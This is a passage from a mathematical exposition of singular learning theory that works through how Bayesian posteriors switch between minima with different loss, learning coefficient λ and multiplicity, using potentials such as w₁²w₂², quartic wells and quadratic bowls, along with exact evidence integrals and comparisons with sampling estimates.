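with h and k chosen so that w = 1 is still a local minimum but has loss C instead of 0. For C = 0.1 this requires h ≈ 0.184 and k ≈ −0.024. The prior is unchanged, and each neighbourhood extends 0.5 to either side of its minimum. Carroll reports that the posterior prefers the raised minimum at first and switches to w = −1 at about n = 17. Numerical integration confirms this, with the crossing between 17 and 18.

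Carroll explains the switch with two-term free energies, ½ log n for the lower minimum and 0.1n + ¼ log n for the raised one. But these curves would cross only if Δλ/ΔL exceeded e, and here it is 2.5, so the formulas give the lower minimum the lower free energy at every n. Carroll concedes in a footnote that the formulas are inadequate at low n and that the animations, which show the actual posterior, demonstrate the switch.

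Putting back the constant 1.06 from the unaltered potential gives a crossing at 17.8, which looks like a success for the full formula. It is partly a coincidence. Raising the minimum also changes its shape: the second derivative at w = 1 is now 1.48 instead of 0, so the minimum is strictly quadratic and its λ is ½, not ¼. At w = −1 the second derivative goes up from 32 to 45.6. If we treat both minima as quadratic, the log n terms cancel and the log-odds of the raised minimum are

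−0.1n + ½ log(45.6/1.48) = −0.1n + 1.71,

which puts the switch at 17.1. A calculation with no difference in λ therefore predicts the switch about as well as one with a difference of ¼. Carroll presents the example as an illustration not to be taken too literally, and as an illustration of a trade-off between loss and flatness it works. It is not evidence that λ caused the switch. The separate wells avoid the difficulty because adding ΔL to w⁴ leaves its shape alone.

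### Constants in a small network

The autoencoder has a larger coefficient gap, which makes its switch cleaner. Δλ is 1.5 and ΔL is 0.02055 between the five-sided and six-sided arrangements of weights. Chen and colleagues take c to be 2.75, which comes entirely from the prior. They put a standard normal prior on every weight and bias, so a parameter's log prior density falls by half its squared distance from the origin, and the six-sided arrangement is farther from the origin.

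The crossing equation then gives n_cr = 601. Without the constant c, it gives about 445, well below the range of 600 to 700 in the posterior samples, so the agreement between theory and experiment depends on including c. For an earlier switch, from a four-sided arrangement to the five-sided one, Chen and colleagues calculate 380 with c and 327 without it.

They also say that the constant terms are not well understood and that attributing them to the prior is an assumption. This leaves out the contribution of curvature, which supplied all of the 1.06 in (w+1)²(w−1)⁴. Nobody has computed that contribution for these arrangements, and it could plausibly be a nat or more. Around n = 600, each nat would move the predicted switch by about 55 data points. The prediction is perhaps accurate to within that amount, and the match to 601 is not evidence of greater accuracy.

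With Δλ = 1.5, the log-odds peak at 7.7 nats at n = 73, which gives the five-sided arrangement 99.95% of the posterior if only two minima compete. The large-n expansion may be quite inaccurate at n = 73, but the difference from the quartic well's 1.15 nats is too large to be an artefact. It comes mostly from Δλ, which multiplies the logarithm. In networks Δλ can be several units, so a higher-loss minimum can hold nearly all of the posterior, which is impossible in one dimension.

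### Switches that λ does not drive

Loss is expected to fall and λ to rise at each switch, but the constants can produce exceptions. Chen and colleagues note that no switch is possible when the new minimum has lower loss, smaller λ and a favourable constant. They use plots of the free energies for cases where it is better in only some of these respects. With two minima, the crossing equation is enough to determine whether a switch occurs in those cases.

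If Δλ = 0 and c is positive, the posterior switches minima at n_cr = c/ΔL. For example, if two quadratic wells have the same shape but differ in loss by 0.001, and the prior is 20 times denser at the higher one, the posterior switches to the lower one at about n = 3,000.

If Δλ is negative, the lower-loss minimum also has the smaller λ, and only the constant c can favor the other minimum. The equation becomes nΔL + |Δλ| log n = c. Its left side increases with n, so it has exactly one solution, which is above n = 1 when c exceeds ΔL. The argument of W is now positive, so W₀ is the branch to use. If the quartic well is lower by 0.001 and the prior is 20 times denser at the quadratic well, the posterior starts on the quadratic well and switches to the quartic one at about n = 1,200, lowering both loss and λ.

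### Several switches in a row

With more than two minima, the leader can change several times. Ignore the constants and divide the free energy by n. The leading minimum is then the one with the smallest value of

L + λ (log n)/n.

A loss reduction of (log n)/n offsets a one-unit increase in λ. This reduction is 0.046 nats at n = 100, 0.0069 at n = 1,000 and 0.00092 at n = 10,000. As n grows, a smaller reduction in loss is enough for the posterior to favor a minimum with larger λ.

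This restricts the order of switches. If each minimum is plotted as a point with λ on the horizontal axis and L on the vertical one, a switch between two minima happens when the slope of the line joining them equals −(log n)/n. Later switches happen at larger n, so their slopes must be less steep, and the path through the minima that successively dominate the posterior is convex. Chen and colleagues derive this by comparing the ratios Δλ/ΔL of two successive switches. Their own sequence fits this pattern, with a slope of −0.0177 from the four-sided to the five-sided arrangement and −0.0137 from the five-sided to the six-sided one. However, the λ of the four-sided arrangement was estimated by sampling, not derived.

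A minimum that lies above the convex path never has the largest share of the posterior, but it can still change places with another minimum lower in the ranking. Chen and colleagues count this as a "local" transition, and a change of leader as a "global" one. In the autoencoder, one variant of the five-sided arrangement has a positive bias on the unused input. It has the same λ as the six-sided arrangement but a higher loss. With the published values and constants, this variant overtakes the ordinary five-sided arrangement at about n = 1,600. By then the six-sided arrangement leads both by 19 nats, and each five-sided arrangement has less than a hundred-millionth of the posterior.

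Adding a third well to the one-parameter potential shows the same thing without any estimation. The quadratic well stays at loss 0 and the quartic one at 0.001, while the new well, w⁶, has loss 0.002 and λ = 1/6. With equal prior densities, the sixth-power well has the largest share of the posterior until n is about 549, the quartic well from there to 1,911, and the quadratic well after that. Even while the quartic well's share is the largest, it never exceeds 48%.

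If the loss at the sixth-power well is lowered to 0.0012, the quartic point lies above the line joining the other two, and the lead passes directly from the sixth-power well to the quadratic one at about n = 2,170. The quartic well is not far behind, though. If the prior density there is doubled, it leads from the first data point to about n = 2,690, and the sixth-power well never leads.

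## The potential w₁²w₂² and its exact integral

The minima so far have been single points on a line, all with multiplicity m = 1. With two parameters the loss can be lowest along whole curves, and m can rise to 2 where two such curves cross. The simplest case is

L(w₁, w₂) = w₁²w₂².

The loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the minima fill both coordinate axes, two lines that cross at the origin.

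### Where the crossing lines come from

This potential also arises from a normal model, like the earlier ones. If the model has variance ½ and mean w₁w₂, and the true mean is 0, its loss is w₁²w₂² up to an additive constant. Changing the model's mean to 3w₁w₂ would only multiply the potential by 9. The product w₁w₂ also appears in the smallest linear network with a hidden unit, because the network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂.

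Shaowei Lin (2011), in *Singular Learning Theory*, gets almost the same potential from coin tosses. Before each toss, someone picks a fair coin with probability t, and otherwise a second coin that lands heads with probability ω. With x = 2ω − 1 and y = 1 − t, the chance of heads is (1 + xy)/2. If the true chance is one half, the excess loss is −½ log(1 − x²y²), which is close to ½x²y² when xy is small. It is zero on the same two lines, x = 0, where the second coin is fair, and y = 0, where nobody picks it.

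### The area of low loss

Let both parameters run from −1 to 1. The loss is at most ε where |w₁w₂| ≤ s, with s = √ε. In the quadrant where both parameters are positive, w₂ can be anything up to 1 as long as w₁ is below s, and anything up to s/w₁ after that. The area in this quadrant is

s + ∫ (s/w₁) dw₁ = s + s log(1/s),

where the integral runs from s to 1. Four quadrants together give

4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε).

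Comparing this with the general law ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) gives λ = ½ and m = 2. Levine uses the same potential to introduce λ and m.

The logarithm comes from the shape of the low-loss region. This region forms a strip around each line, with half-width √ε/r at distance r from the crossing, so it widens towards the crossing. Integrating 1/r along the line gives the logarithm.

At moderate ε, the logarithm makes the exponent look smaller than it is. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the area by a factor of 5.9, from 1.32 to 0.224, whereas the interval for w² in one dimension shrinks tenfold, even though λ is ½ in both cases. Estimating the exponent from this drop in area alone would give 0.385 for the crossing lines.

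### The evidence integral

A uniform prior on the square has density ¼, which is left out here as in the earlier potentials. The evidence is then

Z = ∫∫ exp(−nw₁²w₂²) dw₂ dw₁,

with both integrals from −1 to 1. For fixed w₁ the inner integrand is a Gaussian in w₂, and its integral is

√(π/n) erf(√n |w₁|) / |w₁|,

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 at the origin to 1 at infinity. Substituting t = √n w₁ in the outer integral, and doubling to cover negative w₁, gives

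Z = 2√(π/n) ∫ erf(t)/t dt,

with t from 0 to √n. Now integrate by parts, using log t as the integral of 1/t. The derivative of erf(t) is (2/√π) exp(−t²), so

∫ erf(t)/t dt = erf(√n) log √n − (2/√π) ∫ exp(−t²) log t dt.

For all but the smallest n, erf(√n) is practically 1 and the first term is ½ log n. The last integral is practically the same as the one from 0 to infinity, which equals −(√π/4)(γ + 2 log 2), where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. Putting the pieces together,

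Z = √(π/n) (log n + γ + 2 log 2) ≈ √(π/n) (log n + 1.96).

The bracket is too small by about exp(−n)/(√π n^(3/2)). The formula is 4% too low at n = 1, and by n = 10 the error is below one part in a million.

Shaowei Lin has a theorem that reaches the same result by a route that also works for less convenient potentials. It starts from the integral of L^(−z) over the parameter space, as a function of z. For w₁²w₂² on the square this is

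4/(1 − 2z)² = 1/(z − ½)².

The function has a pole at z = ½, so λ = ½, and the power 2 in the denominator gives m = 2. The theorem then converts the coefficient of each pole into coefficients of the evidence. Here it gives (√π log n − Γ′(½))/√n. Since −Γ′(½) = √π(γ + 2 log 2), the two calculations agree exactly.

The tiny error is special to the pure product. In the coin model, with x and y from 0 to 1, the evidence is √(π/(8n)) (log n + γ + log 2) with a relative error of order 1/n. (Lin's slides print 1/log 2 where the integral gives log 2.)

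### What the logarithm does at finite n

On a plot of −log Z against log n, the slope at large n should be λ. For the crossing lines it is

½ − 1/(log n + 1.96).

| n | Slope | Evidence relative to the single line w₁² | Share with both parameters within 0.1 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 3.3 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 4.4 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 5.6 | 18% |
| 10⁶ | 0.44 | 7.9 | 42% |
| 10⁹ | 0.46 | 11.3 | 59% |
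| 10¹² | 0.47 | 14.8 | 69% |

The slope passes 0.45 at about 68 million data points and 0.49 at about 4 × 10⁴², so nobody could find λ = ½ by measuring the slope at ordinary sample sizes without knowing about the logarithm.

Including the term −log log n from the general expansion reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it, because the exact free energy contains −log(log n + 1.96) instead. The difference is 0.25 nats at n = 1,000 and 0.13 nats at n = 1,000,000, and it vanishes roughly as 2/log n.

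This affects estimates of λ from the evidence. In *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, Rao studies models whose evidence has a closed form and suggests using its slope to diagnose their effective dimension. In rank-r regression, for instance, λ is r/2. With crossing lines, a straight-line fit against log n would give an effective coefficient near 0.4. Even with a log log n term added to correct this, noisy estimates of Z would hardly separate the two terms, because between a thousand and a million data points log log n rises by only 0.69 and is close to a straight line in log n.

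Methods that sample from the posterior also give values below ½. Differentiating log Z with respect to n brings down a factor −L, so the slope of −log Z against log n equals n times the average excess loss under the posterior. The usual estimator, described by Levine, takes this average after dividing the log-likelihood by log n, as if there were only n/log n data points. For n = 10⁶ that is about 72,000 points, and a perfect sampler on w₁²w₂² would return 0.42. The shortfall from ½ is a property of the potential at that sample size, so running the sampler for longer would not remove it.

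Knowing λ exactly does not determine the constant either. Shaowei Lin's slides include a table of 132 patients classified by how often relatives visited them and how long they took to recover. The model has nine parameters, and λ = 7/2 at the best-fitting distribution. The exact free energy is 273.19 nats, computed from an integral that Lin and two colleagues had evaluated as a fraction of very large integers. The negative log-likelihood at the best fit plus (7/2) log n is 275.91 nats, which is 2.7 nats too high. An error of that size, if it did not cancel between two competing minima, would change their posterior odds by a factor of 15.

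### Crossing lines against a single line

Suppose the posterior can choose between two separate squares of the same size and prior density, with loss w₁²w₂² on one and w₁² on the other. The second has a single smooth line of minima. Its evidence is 2√(π/n), so it has the same λ as the crossing lines but m = 1, and the odds in favour of the crossing are

½ (log n + 1.96).

On these squares w₁²w₂² is never larger than w₁², so the crossing has the larger posterior share from the first data point. Its share is 82% at n = 1,000, and it reaches 90% at about 9 million data points and 95% at about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. Its advantage grows much more slowly than the n^(1/4) advantage of a quartic minimum over a quadratic one with equal loss. The odds in favor of the crossing pass 2 at n = 8 and keep rising, so having two lines instead of one, which would account for only a constant factor of 2, does not explain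 its larger share.

The lead also depends on how far the lines extend. If the parameters run from −M to M, the evidence of the crossing becomes

√(π/n) (log n + 4 log M + 1.96),

while the evidence of the single line is 2M√(π/n). With M = 10, and the same prior density on both squares, the single line now leads until n is about 6,800. Far from the crossing the strip around each line is narrow, so the added length is worth much less there than on the line with constant curvature. The larger m does win in the end, as the theory requires, but "in the end" can again mean thousands of data points.

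For an isolated minimum, the edges of the neighbourhood changed the evidence by an exponentially small amount. Here their position affects the constant c however large n becomes, so c for a pair of crossing lines depends on the neighbourhood as well as the crossing. If M goes to infinity at fixed n and fixed density, the integral diverges. David Kewei Lin finds the same divergence in *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning*, using the simpler exponent −nxy for positive x and y. On a square of side M the integral is (log n + 2 log M + γ)/n, again with an exponentially small error, but on the whole quadrant it is infinite.

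### Where the posterior mass sits

The same rescaling gives the share of the posterior in a small square around the crossing. Put w₁ = δu₁ and w₂ = δu₂, where u₁ and u₂ run from −1 to 1. The exponent becomes −nδ⁴u₁²u₂², so the small square behaves like the large one with nδ⁴ data points in place of n. Its evidence is √(π/n) (log n + 4 log δ + 1.96), and its share of the total is

1 + 4 log δ / (log n + 1.96),

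provided nδ⁴ is at least about 1. For δ = 0.1 and n = 10⁶ this is 42%.

For any fixed δ the share tends to 1, so the posterior concentrates at the crossing in the limit. This agrees with the ranking of pairs (λ, m), since every point on the two lines has λ = ½, but the crossing has m = 2 and the other points have m = 1. However, a 90% share for δ = 0.1 would take about 10³⁹ data points. At any realistic sample size, much or most of the posterior lies along the arms of the cross.

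The distribution along an arm has a simple form. The posterior density of w₂ by itself is

erf(√n |w₂|) / (|w₂| (log n + 1.96)),

which is nearly flat for |w₂| below 1/√n and falls as 1/|w₂| beyond that. A density of 1/|w₂| gives equal probability to equal ratios. At n = 10⁶, |w₂| lies between 0.1 and 1 with probability 29%, and between 0.01 and 0.1 with probability 29% again. The same holds for w₁. More data add further decades close to zero, and each decade's share falls slowly to make room for them.

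The largest square around the origin on which the loss nowhere exceeds 1/n is the one where both parameters are below n^(−1/4). Its share of the posterior mass is 2.04/(log n + 1.96), which is 23% at n = 1,000 and 13% at n = 10⁶. This share tends to zero as n grows, so the posterior does not concentrate at the origin. David Kewei Lin finds the same for exp(−nxy), where the leading term of the integral comes entirely from the "legs" along the axes.

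The logarithm can be explained by changing coordinates to μ = w₁w₂, the mean of the normal model, so that the loss is μ². A uniform prior on the square gives μ the density ½ log(1/|μ|), which is infinite at μ = 0. With n data points, the posterior concentrates on values of |μ| around 1/√n, where the prior density is about ¼ log n. This logarithmic spike is weaker than the inverse-square-root spike that changed λ at the quartic minimum, so it changes only m.

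### Other exponents

For the potential w₁^(2a) w₂^(2b), with a and b positive whole numbers, the integral of L^(−z) over the square is

4 / ((1 − 2az)(1 − 2bz)).

It is infinite at 1/(2a) and 1/(2b), which are the ratios (h + 1)/(2k) with h = 0. As before, λ is the smaller of the two, and m = 2 if they are equal. For w₁⁴w₂⁴, both are ¼, so λ = ¼ and m = 2.

Shaowei Lin also proves a general version for potentials that depend on separate sets of parameters. When the potentials are added, their coefficients λ add. When they are multiplied, the product has the smaller of the two λ, and if the λ values are equal, the multiplicities m add. The bowl w₁² + w₂² therefore has λ = 1 and m = 1, while w₁²w₂² has λ = ½ and m = 2.

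The posterior concentrates at the crossing only when the exponents are equal. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ = ¼ and m = 1, and the evidence for large n is 7.25 n^(−1/4) − 3.54 n^(−1/2), with no logarithm. The loss rises as a fourth power away from the line w₂ = 0 and as a square away from w₁ = 0, and the posterior concentrates on the flatter line, w₂ = 0. Along it the density is proportional to |w₁|^(−1/2), so as n grows the probability that |w₁| is below 0.1 tends to √0.1, or 32%, rather than 1. Graziani's two-weight network b·aʳ, with the zero function as the truth, also has unequal exponents.

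The region that the prior covers can change λ. Shaowei Lin gives an example, restated here for this loss, that compares two wedges with a corner at the origin. The wedge 0 ≤ w₂ ≤ w₁ includes part of the flatter line, and λ is 1/4. The wedge 0 ≤ w₁ ≤ w₂ meets that line only at the origin, and λ rises to 1/3.

### Computing λ for any two-parameter polynomial

Most polynomials, such as (w₂² − w₁³)², are not single products of powers. This potential is zero along a curve with a cusp, or sharp point, at the origin. *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* (Jaudon, 2026) gives 5/6 as the exponent for w₂² − w₁³. Squaring a function halves the exponent, so λ = 5/12 for this potential, slightly less than for two crossing lines.

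In many cases a diagram called the Newton polygon gives λ directly. Each term w₁ⁱw₂ʲ in the potential contributes the point (i, j) and everything above and to the right of it, and the polygon is the smallest convex region that contains all of these. If the diagonal enters this region at (δ, δ), the candidate for λ is 1/δ. The potential w₁²w₂² has only the point (2, 2), so the candidate is ½. The squared cusp has points at (0, 4), (3, 2) and (6, 0), which give δ = 12/5 and λ = 5/12.

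The diagram can give the wrong λ. The potential (w₂ − w₁)² has points at (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), so δ = 1 and the candidate for λ is 1. But its zero set is a single line, for which λ is ½. The error can be detected from the factor w₂ − w₁, which occurs twice, more than δ times. Replacing w₂ by w₂ + w₁ turns the potential into w₂², and the diagram then gives ½.

Sometimes the replacements never end. For example, the potential (w₂ − w₁w₂ − w₁)² is zero along the curve w₂ = w₁/(1 − w₁), whose power series w₁ + w₁² + w₁³ + … is infinite, and each replacement removes only one term. The candidates 1, 3/4, 2/3, 5/8, 3/5, … approach ½ but never reach it.

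Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) solve this problem in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, with the first algorithm that computes λ at the origin exactly for every polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. They prove that fewer than (d₂ + ½)d₁ replacements are enough to determine λ, where d₁ and d₂ are the highest powers of w₁ and w₂. If the diagram still gives the wrong value after that, λ is 1/k, where k is the number of times the factor causing the error occurs. In the example where the replacements never end, the bound is 5 and k = 2, so the algorithm stops and returns ½.

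Their test case is a small two-parameter network that multiplies a pair of numbers by the same 2 × 2 matrix in every layer and raises the results to a fixed power between layers. The true function is zero. They compare the exact λ with an estimate from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a standard way of sampling from the posterior. The comparison below is for squaring between layers.

| Layers | Exact λ | Sampling estimate |
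|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 0.677 |
| 2 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 3/28 = 0.107 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 1/20 = 0.050 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 3/124 = 0.024 | 0.006 |

All the exact values, including those for third and fourth powers, fit the formula 3(r − 1)/(4(r^L − 1)) for power r and L layers, a pattern that would have been hard to find from the estimates. The exact method took a twentieth of a second for one layer and under four minutes for five. Sampling took seven to ten minutes, though the two methods ran on different computers. The exact method did not finish within an hour for the deepest networks with higher powers, where the sampler also became unstable.

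Every estimate is too low, by 10% at one layer and 75% at five. A multiplicity above 1 would lower the estimates, as it does for the crossing lines, but it cannot explain the error at one layer, where the potential is a square in one direction plus a fourth power in another, so λ = ½ + ¼ and m = 1. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same sampler settings throughout and point out that such estimators are sensitive to them, so the table is poor evidence about how well a carefully tuned sampler would do.

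A more basic limitation of the algorithm for posterior shares is that it returns λ but not m or the constant. It would give λ = ½ for both w₁² and w₁²w₂². It also needs a polynomial whose ratio to the true loss stays between two positive constants near the minimum. Such a polynomial is easy to find for polynomial networks but not for networks in general.

At a smooth point of the zero set, λ is 1/k, where k is the power of the factor that vanishes there. So λ is ½ everywhere on the two arms of w₁²w₂² away from the origin. Only finitely many crossings, cusps and other special points remain. The algorithm can handle each of them after a shift of coordinates, but points with irrational coordinates still need further work.

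Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no method for three or more parameters that avoids the full change of variables in Hironaka's theorem, which is usually impractical to compute. Algorithms exist for the corresponding exponent over the complex numbers, but it can differ from the real exponent. Jaudon's example is x² + y² + z², which vanishes only at the origin if the variables are real but on a surface if they are complex. The real exponent is 3/2, as for any quadratic minimum in three dimensions, and the complex one is 1.

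## w₁²w₂² against a quadratic bowl, with the loss gap in either direction

A quadratic minimum in two dimensions has λ = 1, twice the value for the crossing lines of w₁²w₂². Suppose the posterior can divide its mass between the crossing lines and a round bowl,

a(u² + v²),

where a sets the steepness. If the crossing lines have slightly higher loss, the difference in λ can make the posterior switch from them to the bowl. If the bowl has the higher loss, the crossing lines are better on both counts, and the rule "minimise nL + λ log n" picks them at every n. For a wide bowl, that can be wrong for hundreds of data points.

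As before, the crossing lines lie in a square from −1 to 1. The bowl has a separate square, and the prior density is the same on both. A three-dimensional normal model with variance ½ in each coordinate and true mean at the origin gives these losses if its mean is (w₁w₂, 0, 0) on the first square and (√a u, √a v, 0) on the bowl's square. Changing the last coordinate of the mean to √ΔL on either square raises the minimum there by ΔL.

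The bowl's evidence is the product of two Gaussian integrals, π/(na), if the square it is integrated over is wide enough. The exact integral for the crossing lines gives √(π/n) (log n + 1.96).

### The bowl has the higher loss

With the bowl raised by ΔL, its log-odds against the crossing lines are

−nΔL − ½ log n − log(log n + 1.96) − log a + 0.57.

Every term that contains n lowers the bowl's odds as n grows, so only the constant can favor the bowl. For a = 0.01, −log a is 4.61 nats. The table gives the bowl's posterior share for this a and ΔL = 0.001, with the bowl on each of the squares [−2, 2]² and [−1, 1]².

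| n | Bowl's share, −2 to 2 | Bowl's share, −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 61% |
| 50 | 79% | 65% |
| 100 | 71% | 63% |
| 200 | 59% | 56% |
| 296 | 50% | 49% |
| 500 | 37% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 19% |
| 3,000 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The formula π/(na) predicts that the lead changes at n ≈ 296. The standard deviation of u is 0.41 there, so a square from −2 to 2 cuts off about two millionths of the bowl's evidence. A square from −1 to 1 cuts off 3%, which moves the change to about n = 286. At n = 10 the formula fails for both squares because it gives 31.4, and the integral cannot exceed the square's area, which is 16 or 4. The larger square also has four times the prior mass of the crossing lines' square, which explains most of the bowl's early lead in the middle column. The bowl still leads on squares of equal size, so the extra area does not cause the lead to change.

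The lead also changes without a loss gap. When ΔL = 0, the switch happens at n ≈ 475 (472 on the smaller square), and raising the bowl only makes it happen at a smaller n. Widening the bowl greatly delays the switch. With equal losses and a = 0.001, the bowl leads until n ≈ 22,000.

A larger λ does not prevent this, because a smaller λ guarantees more near-optimal parameters only when the tolerance ε is small enough. The bowl's excess loss is at most ε over an area of πε/a, or 314ε for a = 0.01. For the crossing lines, the corresponding area is 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε). The bowl has the larger area until ε falls below about 0.0026. The relevant tolerance at sample size n is roughly 1/n, so the smaller λ has no visible advantage until there are a few hundred data points.

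LaMont and Wiggins write the bowl's constant as a sample size N₀ that absorbs the prior, so the free energy of a regular model with K parameters grows as (K/2) log(n/N₀). For the bowl with a uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1, N₀ is π/(4a), which is 79 for a = 0.01 and 0.79 for a = 1. When n is below N₀, the data hardly narrow the posterior within a wide bowl, so the penalty λ log n has not yet started to grow. They call N₀ the critical sample size, but it is defined for a single minimum and is not the n_cr at which two minima have equal shares.

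It is easy to mistake this for a switch driven by λ, since the posterior leaves a regular minimum for a degenerate one with lower loss. But when λ drives a switch, the minimum that leads first has the smaller λ, and here it has the larger one. Changing one ingredient at a time confirms this:

- Replace the crossing lines with a second bowl with a = 1, so that both minima have λ = 1. The posterior still switches, at n = log(100)/0.001, or about 4,600.
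- Keep the crossing lines and give the raised bowl a = 1. The bowl never leads, because on squares of equal size w₁²w₂² is nowhere larger than u² + v².

The difference in width is therefore what produces the switch. The difference in λ makes it happen sooner.

The same thing happens in one dimension with w⁴. Put a wide parabola ΔL + aw² against a quartic minimum w⁴ with loss 0. The parabola's log-odds are

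−nΔL − ¼ log n − ½ log a − 0.02,

and for a = 0.01 and ΔL = 0.001 it leads until n ≈ 658. With equal losses it leads until about 9,100. Widening the parabola from a = 1 to a = 0.01 has the same effect on the odds as making the prior ten times denser there, so this is a curvature version of the earlier case in which a dense prior held the posterior at a quadratic minimum.

### The crossing lines have the higher loss

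Now give the bowl a loss of 0 and a = 1, and raise the crossing lines by ΔL = 0.01. The lower-loss minimum has the larger λ, with Δλ = ½, so the switch is of the kind that the two-term rule describes. The log-odds of the crossing lines are

−nΔL + ½ log n + log(log n + 1.96) − 0.57,

where 0.57 is ½ log π. Here both squares can run from −1 to 1, because the bowl is narrow enough for π/n to be accurate from about n = 10.

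| n | Crossing lines' share, exact integrals | Share from nL + λ log n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 74% |
| 100 | 93% | 79% |
| 282 | 81% | 50% |
| 458 | 50% | 18% |
| 600 | 22% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The crossing lines' exact share of the posterior peaks at 94% near n = 66. The two-term rule correctly predicts which minimum wins first and which wins last as n grows, but it puts the switch at n = 282, when the crossing lines still have four fifths of the posterior.

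Adding terms does not bring the prediction steadily closer to the exact value. The last column gives the same comparison for a gap a hundred times smaller.

| Terms kept | n_cr for ΔL = 0.01 | n_cr for ΔL = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| nL + λ log n | 282 | 54,500 |
| the same, with −(m−1) log log n | 492 | 80,700 |
| the same, with the constant as well | 425 | 74,500 |
| exact integrals | 458 | 76,300 |

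Near this switch, changing the log-odds by one nat moves n_cr by about 116 data points when ΔL = 0.01. The two-term rule omits the double logarithm, which is 1.82 nats at n = 492 and accounts for the whole difference between 282 and 492.

The estimate of 492 differs from the exact 458 because it omits two terms with opposite effects. The constant −0.57 favours the bowl. The evidence of the crossing lines contains log n + 1.96 rather than log n, which adds 0.28 nats in their favour. The net error is 0.30 nats, or about 34 data points.

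Including the constant but not the 1.96 gives 425, which is wrong by almost as much as the two-term rule, in the other direction. This expansion contains every term that does not vanish as n goes to infinity, but the missing 1.96 still contributes 0.16 nats at the switch for the smaller gap. Keeping the constant and leaving out the double logarithm gives 210, which is less accurate than either.

Even the "exact" value depends on how far the arms of the cross extend, as it does in the comparison with a single line. Extending both squares to [−10, 10], with the same prior density, moves the switch to about 544.

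As before, estimates of λ from the posterior near the switch are too low. λ can be estimated as n times the mean excess loss or as n² times its variance. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) relates these estimates to the first and second derivatives of the free energy and notes that they share a limit but need not agree at finite sample size. For the bowl, both are 1 at any n large enough for π/n to hold. For the crossing lines at n = 458, the mean gives 0.376 and the variance gives 0.361, while the true λ is 0.5. Using 0.376 instead of 0.5 in the two-term rule moves its prediction from 282 to about 369. The biased estimate predicts better than the true coefficient because it includes the local slope of the double logarithm.

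Multiplicity 2 is not confined to toy potentials. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, study matrix completion, in which a model fills in a partly observed matrix by writing it as a product of two factors. For a square matrix of true rank r and factors with a larger inner dimension H, they find m = 2 when H + r is odd and m = 1 when it is even, so long as H + r is at most twice the size of the matrix. The potential w₁²w₂² is the one-by-one case with a true value of zero. (The printed formula gives λ = ¼ there, apparently through a sign error, since the exact integral gives ½.)

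### Pairings by the signs of the two differences

The two-term rule allows for only one kind of switch. The table sets out when others can occur, for n above 1.

| Loss and λ | Choice of nL + λ log n | What a switch requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-loss minimum has larger λ | Higher-loss minimum over a range of n if ΔL < Δλ/e, then the lower-loss one | A small enough gap, given the constants |
| Lower-loss minimum has the same λ | Lower-loss minimum throughout | A constant or larger m in favour of the higher-loss minimum |
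| Lower-loss minimum has smaller λ | Lower-loss minimum throughout | The same |
| Equal loss, different λ | Smaller λ throughout | A constant or larger m in favour of the larger λ |
| Equal loss, same λ | A tie | Constants and multiplicities that favour different minima |

The raised crossing lines belong in the top row and the raised bowl in the third. A difference in multiplicity alone can produce a second-row case. Crossing lines raised by 0.001 and the single line w₁² at loss 0, on squares of the same size, both have λ = ½, so the two-term rule always favors the single line. But the crossing lines lead until n is about 1,537, because their evidence has the extra factor ½(log n + 1.96).

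The rows with equal loss apply to averaged potentials. For sampled data, *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) finds an additional term when the tied minima correspond to different distributions.

### Which terms can be left out

Only the difference in a term between the two minima affects the comparison. If both have m = 1, the double logarithm cancels however large n is, and if they also have the same curvature and prior density, much of the constant may cancel too. When a difference remains, whether it can be left out depends on how far it moves the switch relative to n_cr. For the raised crossing lines, the two-term rule is 38% too low at ΔL = 0.01 and 29% too low at ΔL = 0.0001. The relative error goes to zero as the gap shrinks, but this hundredfold reduction in the gap lowers it by only about a quarter.

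Chen and colleagues absorb the double logarithm into the constant. This works well here if the constant is computed from the actual integral at a nearby sample size. If everything except −nΔL + ½ log n is fixed at its value for n = 100, the predicted switch is at n = 435. Fixing it at its value for n = 1,000 gives 469. The double logarithm changes so slowly that treating it as constant causes a much smaller error than omitting it.

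They also rearrange the crossing equation to compare the size of the terms:

n/log n = (Δλ + c/log n)/ΔL.

In their autoencoder they judge c/log n to be roughly a tenth of Δλ, but by their own numbers it is 29% of Δλ for the switch from the five-sided to the six-sided arrangement. For the raised crossing lines, it is 50% if the double logarithm is counted in c. They call the analysis inconclusive for two possible switches between four-sided arrangements at small n, because modest changes in λ or the constants could remove the crossing. The raised bowl is an extreme case of the same sensitivity, since without its constant there would be no switch.

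An upper bound on the free energy remains valid without the (m−1) log log n term, but dropping that term when subtracting one free energy from another may favour either side. Wang and Yang, for example, bound the average excess loss under a posterior, and their bound contains λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant. They point out that the term with m can only reduce the bound, so it is safe to drop.

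Their work also suggests that constants could be large in bigger models. In matrix completion, their upper bound on the constant grows roughly as H² for a matrix of fixed size, while λ is at most proportional to H. The true constant may be far below that bound, but the result does not guarantee that λ log n exceeds the constant at a realistic n.

Calculating λ does not show whether the constant is large. Wang and Yang note that multiplying the loss by a fixed factor, such as the steepness a, changes only that constant in the expansion.

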